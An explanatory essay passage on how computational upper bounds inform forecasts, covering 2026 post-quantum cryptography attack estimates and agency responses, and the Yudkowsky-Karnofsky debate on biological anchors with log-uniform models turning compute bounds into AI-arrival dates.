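The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel that studied the work before publication, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. 2^1000 is about 10^301, the factor that made it hopeless to search through all 1,000-bit programs. Older attacks on these standards need far fewer operations, though they are still impractical, so the new attack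 doesn't lower the bound on the number of operations needed to break them.

The attack matters because, if engineers enlarged the structured parts of the lattices, security would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It recommends continuing the transition, since a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources.

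NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its new standards. It urged organizations to adopt them faster and called for new projections of how long the old methods will remain adequate. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

### Unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use

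On 2 December, three US agencies announced a different problem: AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption already in use. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. But the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks, which already faced a 1 January deadline, to speed up their transition (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

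Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's published research. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse said that such deadlines "aren't optional", and Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

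Outsiders have been guessing which algorithms are affected. Soghoian describes one analyst who inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone has found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used alternative to RSA, that works on ordinary computers. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company the government had briefed, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. The NSA's guidance nevertheless suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure for systems that can't yet change. The longer key would help little against Shor's algorithm. By Gidney's figures, breaking it takes only about 1.5 times as many logical qubits and three times as many Toffoli gates as breaking a 2,048-bit key.

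Nobody outside the group that knows the secret can derive a date from this discovery without knowing the method or the resources it requires. The discovery is only evidence that an attack on some common system requires fewer resources than the published bound.

### Why officials can act on the published bound

The quantum estimates guide policy better than most bounds because their assumptions are explicit. Gidney published his gate counts, layout and code, so a critic can dispute the error rate or the storage scheme and recalculate the total. Other researchers have done this repeatedly, and officials can revise a deadline when the estimates change.

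The consequences of being wrong also favour acting early. Moving early means spending money sooner than necessary if quantum computers arrive late, but if they arrive before the transition is complete, nobody can make the stolen messages secret again. Officials don't need the bound to be close to the resources an attack would actually require, because a lower requirement would only strengthen the case for moving.

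Moving early still has risks. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the new algorithms are relatively young. Running old and new encryption together addresses much of that concern. Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down, and setting deadlines years ahead helps with this.

Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules that would give it a first look at findings from any future work. If the best attacks stay secret, the published bound could remain too high for years, and officials who rely on it would set their deadlines too late.

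## How far a bound should move a forecast

An AI forecaster has to give probabilities, unlike officials replacing RSA, who can act on a bound without estimating a probability for each year. Knowing that some amount of computation would probably be enough for transformative AI doesn't settle how likely it is to arrive by 2036 or 2060. People argued about this at length in late 2021, and part of the answer is arithmetic.

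### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacks the whole family of forecasts through an imagined dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy, and an anonymous believer in the evolution estimate. He thinks the arrival date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph available computing power, but nobody can graph the growth of knowledge, and he says we know almost nothing about how much computing power each level of knowledge would require. AI arrives when available computing power meets the falling requirement, so a graph of available computing power alone isn't enough to find the date.

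His best-known argument is about energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks AI should have arrived when engineers could first supply 20 watts to a computer. That comparison is obviously absurd because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He expects AI to use computation just as differently from brains or evolution, and thinks comparing their computation sounds more reasonable only because we don't know the details.

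The dialogue's Open Philanthropy character then asks whether the calculation gives at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the design can work at all, which he thinks is probably false. He suspected that a brain-sized GPT network, trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the output of 107 separate models. Nobody knew how to get far better predictions by putting far more computation into one model. An estimate of the price of a gigantic version of those methods would not have put an upper bound on when transformative AI would arrive.

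Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's estimated rate of algorithmic progress against the past. If better algorithms halve the required computation every two to three years, then a program using only 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. That is very hard to believe, because researchers in 2006 were only starting to train networks with more than a few layers.

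### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* mainly objects that the critique treats a bound as a best estimate. Cotra's argument allows for routes to transformative AI that take less compute, including ones with no connection to modern machine learning.

Karnofsky says he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if the world were different in several ways. For example, AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, and show insect-like abilities when using about as much power as an insect's brain. There would also have to be no better measure than watts, and he thinks computation is better. He finds it hard to see how the total computation used by evolution could be irrelevant, given that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

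The energy analogy defeats Moravec's forecast, because Moravec assumed that a computer as fast as a brain would be nearly enough for human-level AI. It is much weaker against an argument that describes how to build the system. The long-horizon anchor describes a training run that engineers could begin if they had the money and the training tasks, whereas nobody has a procedure for turning 20 watts into a mind.

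Yudkowsky wrote that the claim that this run would succeed was "probably false". Karnofsky wrote "probably true" of a slightly modified version, in which developers use something close to GPT and have decades to improve the methods and training environments. The evidence from the five years since favours Karnofsky's view. Larger networks descended from GPT kept improving far past the point where Yudkowsky expected them to level off. But developers also added long reasoning and practice on tasks with checkable answers, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's prediction about the unmodified design.

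A commenter, greghb, who had worked on benchmarks for language models, raised what may be a better objection. Extra computation helped GPT-3 because the internet contains so much text to predict. Nobody knew what data would teach a network to do research, or even how to tell whether the existing data contained enough information. Karnofsky found this more compelling than the points Yudkowsky had focused on. He answered that once computing was plentiful, companies would turn their money and attention to data and have decades to solve the problem. His answer is plausible, but it makes the bound depend on a forecast of what researchers will invent.

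### What Karnofsky concluded about 2036, 2060 and 2100

Karnofsky turned the bound into probabilities by asking how surprised he would be if transformative AI had not arrived by a given year. On Cotra's projections, by 2060 companies could afford about the largest training runs anyone could argue were necessary, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve other problems. By 2100, companies could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed.

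| Year | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| By 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| By 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

These forecasts are much less confident than the phrase "latest plausible date" suggests. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if AI had not arrived by 2060, and on most subjects he would put that at 60 to 65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thinks people who predict something so extraordinary carry a burden of proof. Cotra's model alone gave slightly higher probabilities, which Scott Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* reports as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

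A second commenter accepted the burden of proof for guessing the date but thought it reversed for deciding what to do, because preparing too early mostly wastes some effort, while waiting too long may leave no time to prepare. Karnofsky agreed, and said he often acts as though 10 to 15 years remain, even though his median forecast was 2060.

The table limits which opinions are reasonable, as well as which dates. Karnofsky is saying that a person who gives a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2060 should explain what will go wrong during 40 years of abundant computing. He would also question anyone above 75%, but his case against early dates rests mainly on the burden of proof and a lack of strong arguments for them. He sees nothing in Cotra's report that should change the mind of someone who expects transformative AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology.

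Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 had come from somewhere other than the calculation. He cited a rule attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that a trend line through past forecasts doesn't fit the rule well, that his own median was 40 years away, and that others who had read the same report estimated 15 years or less. Cotra's spreadsheet clearly doesn't lead everyone to the same answer, though people could still adjust the inputs to get a date that sounds reasonable.

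### Can an estimate be too late and still not be a bound?

Near the end of the part about Cotra's report, Yudkowsky has his opponent point out an inconsistency. Yudkowsky had said that the 2050 forecast was predictably too late, but that it was not a soft upper bound. If a date is predictably too late, AI will probably arrive before it, which is what a soft upper bound means. If instead the method might fail or need far more computation than Cotra allowed, the date is not a bound, but there is also no reason to call it too late.

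Yudkowsky writes, "There's some justice to that," and revises his position. He now says that the biological estimate provides very little information about the date and that, separately, his own view of AI implies that 2050 is too late.

The revised position is consistent, because a person can believe that AI will arrive before 2050 without thinking that Cotra's calculation is evidence for it, just as they could believe it will arrive before a date picked from a hat. But the revision narrows the disagreement. Both sides expected AI before the expensive method becomes affordable, and they disagreed only about whether that method gave anyone a reason to expect it.

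Yudkowsky then offers a way to use the biology, which he calls a clever argument for people whose errors he can't all correct. In 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to get AI than a vast evolutionary tournament among programs, requiring about 10^43 operations. By 2020 they had gradient descent, which he says reduced the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude, bringing it closer to what a single brain uses. Further discoveries should bring it closer still, but he doesn't think anyone can predict how fast.

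This resembles an upper-bound argument with the bound falling over time. It also shows how Cotra's critics wanted her to allow for improvements larger than a steady halving every few years. Yudkowsky gave the example of mixture-of-experts, a technique that uses only part of a network for each input, though he didn't expect it to succeed. Developers have since used it to build many of their largest models.

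### Spreading the probability below the bound

The quantitative argument came from the discussion after Karnofsky's reply. A critic asked what anyone could conclude from the figure of 10^43, and whether the argument would change if evolution had needed 10^60.

Another commenter answered with a simple rule. Suppose we know that 10^23 FLOP, roughly what GPT-3 used, is too little with the methods of 2020, and that 10^43 is enough. If we know nothing else, a log-uniform distribution is a reasonable starting point. The probability that C FLOP is enough is then

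$$P(C)=\frac{\log_{10}C-23}{43-23}$$

The range from 10^23 to 10^43 covers 20 orders of magnitude, so each gets a 5% probability, and there is an even chance that 10^33 is enough. Raising the upper end to 10^63 would double the range to 40 orders of magnitude and halve the probability that the next one will be the one that works, from 5% to 2.5%.

(The figure of 10^43 comes from Yudkowsky's dialogue, in which he says he has forgotten the exact number. With Cotra's 10^41 as the upper end, each order of magnitude gets about 5.6%, so the mistake hardly matters here.)

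The commenter didn't claim that the rule works everywhere. If the known range ran from 2^(2^10) to 2^(2^100), a log-uniform distribution would put the median at 2^(2^99), but the commenter would guess something nearer 2^(2^50). For ranges this large, it seems more natural to spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the exponent.

That choice hardly affects the forecast from the evolution bound, moving the median from 10^33 to about 10^31.4. It matters much more for the search through all 1,000-bit programs, whose bound is 10^301 before counting the time to run them. There the log-uniform median is 10^162, and the alternative gives about 10^83. When a bound is so high that the median depends mainly on how the forecaster chose to spread the probability, the bound adds almost nothing to the forecast.

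### Does evolution's cost say anything about another method?

The critic was astonished that anyone would defend the rule. Programmers often find ways to make an algorithm ten times faster, but a speedup of 10^10 nearly always requires a fundamentally different algorithm, and the critic saw no reason to infer anything about the new algorithm from the old one's running time. The critic also asked whether the rule would apply to spaceships. If a weak proof showed that interstellar travel was possible with fuel Y times better than today's, would there be an even chance of managing it with fuel √Y times better?

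The commenter was willing to say yes, as a first guess for someone with no other information. A slow algorithm is often an important sign that a problem is solvable, and reductions like the one from 10^40 to 10^30 seemed routine. The amount of computation one approach needs is also often a useful guide to how much a very different one needs. Factoring gives some support for this, since better algorithms reduced the computation needed for the 129-digit challenge by a factor of about 6×10^14.

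The two sides make different assumptions about whether the amounts of compute that different methods need are related, but neither wrote its assumption down. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that trained networks will be enough somewhere between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, spread evenly so that each order of magnitude gets 2.5%, and a 50% chance that they need more or never work. The forecaster then learns that rerunning evolution would certainly work and would take 10^43 FLOP.

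If the two compute requirements are unrelated, the forecaster has learned nothing new about networks. Each order of magnitude keeps its 2.5%, and the other 50% is now at 10^43. The forecast now has a latest date, but no earlier date has become more likely. If instead evolution's success shows that many kinds of search can find intelligence fairly easily, some of the 50% should move to lower amounts. In the extreme case, all of it spreads evenly and each order of magnitude gets 5%, as under the simple rule.

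The right answer is probably between 2.5% and 5%. Both methods depend on how complicated a mind has to be and whether a process without much insight can find one, but they differ in how they search and what they learn from. A bound based on a larger version of an existing network should therefore raise the chance of success at slightly smaller sizes much more than a bound based on evolution does.

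The size of the change also depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Kokotajlo, who took part in the discussion, thought people should already put at least 90% of their probability below 10^43. For someone who did, learning that 10^43 is certainly enough could raise the probabilities of lower amounts by at most a ninth, if they all rose in proportion. It might double them for someone who had put 50% below 10^43.

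### Kokotajlo's two thought experiments

Another participant had pointed out that 10^43 operations would take about a hundred days on a computer that captured half the Sun's output and performed six billion operations per joule. The participant doubted that any reader seriously expected people to build such a computer before they built AI, and so saw no use for the number.

Kokotajlo replied with a thought experiment. Suppose every country forbids AI experiments that use more than ten times the computation of the largest run so far. Then somebody proves that a hundred times would be enough for human-level AI. Nobody would be allowed to do a run that large, but everyone should expect human-level AI sooner than before, because if a hundred times is enough, ten times may also be enough, or may become enough after some years of research.

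Under the log-uniform rule, the proof raises the chance that the permitted tenfold increase is enough from 5% to 50%, because it narrows the range from 20 orders of magnitude to two. Even if a tenfold increase falls short at first, algorithms that improve threefold a year would make up the remaining factor of ten in about two years.

The critic rightly objected that the example works because the gap is small and a tenfold saving is ordinary. A bound ten or twenty orders of magnitude away may be less useful, but the ban still proves that a bound can matter even if nobody ever carries out the method.

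Kokotajlo had described a larger thought experiment in March 2021, in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). He asked readers to imagine that every computer in 2020 suddenly became a trillion times faster, and to say what researchers could build within a few years without any major new ideas. He suggested five projects:

- OmegaStar would train a gigantic successor to AlphaStar on a large library of video games, along with text.
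- Amp(GPT-7) would train a vastly larger GPT and then organize many copies of it to work on hard problems together.
- Crystal Nights would evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world. The name comes from a short story by Greg Egan.
- Skunkworks would use extremely detailed physical simulations to search automatically through designs for machines such as rockets.
- Neuromorph would start from imperfect brain scans and use training to fill in what the scans had missed.

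Kokotajlo thought it very likely that at least one of these would be transformative. A trillion times GPT-3's training computation is about 10^35 FLOP, just above Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Anyone who agreed with him should therefore have put most of their probability below 10^35 FLOP and had an earlier median date than Cotra's.

Several methods help only to the extent that they can fail for different reasons. If each of the five methods had a 30% chance of working and the chances were independent, at least one would work with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If all five depended on the same missing insight, the probability would still be 30%. The methods are fairly varied. Neuromorph could succeed even if networks trained from scratch never could, and Skunkworks doesn't need general intelligence. But OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both rely on large networks, and Crystal Nights and OmegaStar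 both need environments that teach general skills.

The essay's weakness is that readers have to judge projects nobody can try, and they might find the list convincing just because it is vivid and long. Still, its question is better than "when will AI arrive?" because readers can examine each project and say what would stop it.

### From orders of magnitude to dates

To turn the log-uniform rule into dates, assume that developers could afford 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and that effective compute then grows by a factor g each year. The wait until an even chance of success is half the range divided by the yearly growth:

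$$t_{50}=\frac{10}{\log_{10} g}$$

At 3.6-fold growth, the rate implied by Cotra's forecast, this takes 18 years and the median is 2038. At 10.7-fold growth, the rate in the 2026 scorecard, it takes just under 10 years and the median is 2030. Growth reaches the end of the range in 2056 at the slower rate and in 2039 at the faster one.

| Assumption | Median at 3.6-fold growth | Median at 10.7-fold growth |
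|---|---|---|
| The requirement is between 10^23 and 10^43 | 2038 | 2030 |
| The upper end is 10^41 | 2036 | 2029 |
| The upper end is 10^63 | 2056 | 2039 |
| There is a 20% chance that no amount in the range works | 2042 | 2032 |
| Everything affordable up to 2026 has fallen short | 2041 | 2033 |
| Both of the last two | 2045 | 2035 |

If the construction has a 20% chance of failing, each order of magnitude adds 4 percentage points to the probability of success instead of 5. Success then becomes more likely than not after 12.5 orders of magnitude instead of 10, and its probability never rises above 80%, however much computation people buy. These figures are too pessimistic if failure only means that one method doesn't work, since another might.

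Each larger training run that doesn't produce transformative AI raises the lower end of the range. By 2026, at the faster rate, developers could afford the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. If that was not enough, about 14 orders of magnitude remain, and each gets 7.2% of the probability. In a log-uniform model with steady growth, the median is always halfway between the present and the year developers reach the top of the range, so it moves six months later for every year in which AI doesn't arrive, even though the chance of success in the next year keeps rising.

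The same failures should make a forecaster trust the bound less. A forecaster who initially put the chance that the construction doesn't work at 20% should have raised it to about 27% by 2026 at the faster rate. If runs equivalent to 10^38 FLOP also fell short, the chance would reach 50%. The bound would therefore look more doubtful as developers approached it, when a forecaster would most want to rely on it.

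The growth rate matters more than most other assumptions in the table. A hundredfold error in the upper end moves the median by about a year or two, while using the slower growth rate instead of the faster one adds between 7 and 17 years. Yudkowsky complained that nobody could graph the growth of knowledge, and the 2026 scorecard partly supports him, because algorithms were the input Cotra got most wrong.

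### What weight the bound has in late 2026

When Cotra wrote her report, forecasters had few direct measurements of how close AI was to doing a researcher's job. They now have METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

If the longest time horizon is 24 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in about 11 months and a working year (2,000 hours) in a little over two years. If it doubled every eight months instead, it would take a little over four years to reach a working year.

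This kind of trend is much closer to Thompson's chess ratings than anything in the biological anchors report is, because it shows how performance on real tasks is changing. But nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate most research, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, often with answers that a computer can check. A model that succeeds half the time on year-long programming projects might still be poor at choosing which experiment to run.

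The bound can't fill that gap because it concerns computation and gives no target in hours. Someone who trusts the measured trend probably already puts nearly all their probability far below 10^43, so learning that 10^43 is enough would hardly change their forecast. The bound is more useful to someone who distrusts benchmarks and wants another reason to think AI won't take centuries.

The log-uniform rule can also give a rough check on later dates. Starting from 10^29 FLOP in 2026 and a 27% chance that the construction fails, it gives about a 55% chance of transformative AI by 2036 if effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, and about 30% if growth slows to 3.6-fold. In 2021 Karnofsky had trouble sympathizing with anyone who put the chance above 50%. Because compute has grown since then, his kind of reasoning can now give a probability above 50%, but only if companies sustain an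 exceptional rate of growth for ten more years.

The bound is compatible with a median date of 2047 for transformative AI, but a forecaster who gives that date has to explain the delay. If the requirement lies between 10^29 and 10^43 FLOP, a 2047 median means effective compute would grow only about 2.1-fold a year from now on, compared with 10.7-fold a year since 2020. Growth could fall that far if spending stopped rising, chips kept improving 1.49-fold a year, and algorithms improved only about 1.4-fold a year, which is close to the rate Cotra assumed in 2020. A forecaster who expects faster growth needs another reason for the delay, such as missing data, slow experiments in the physical world, or a limit on what current methods can learn.
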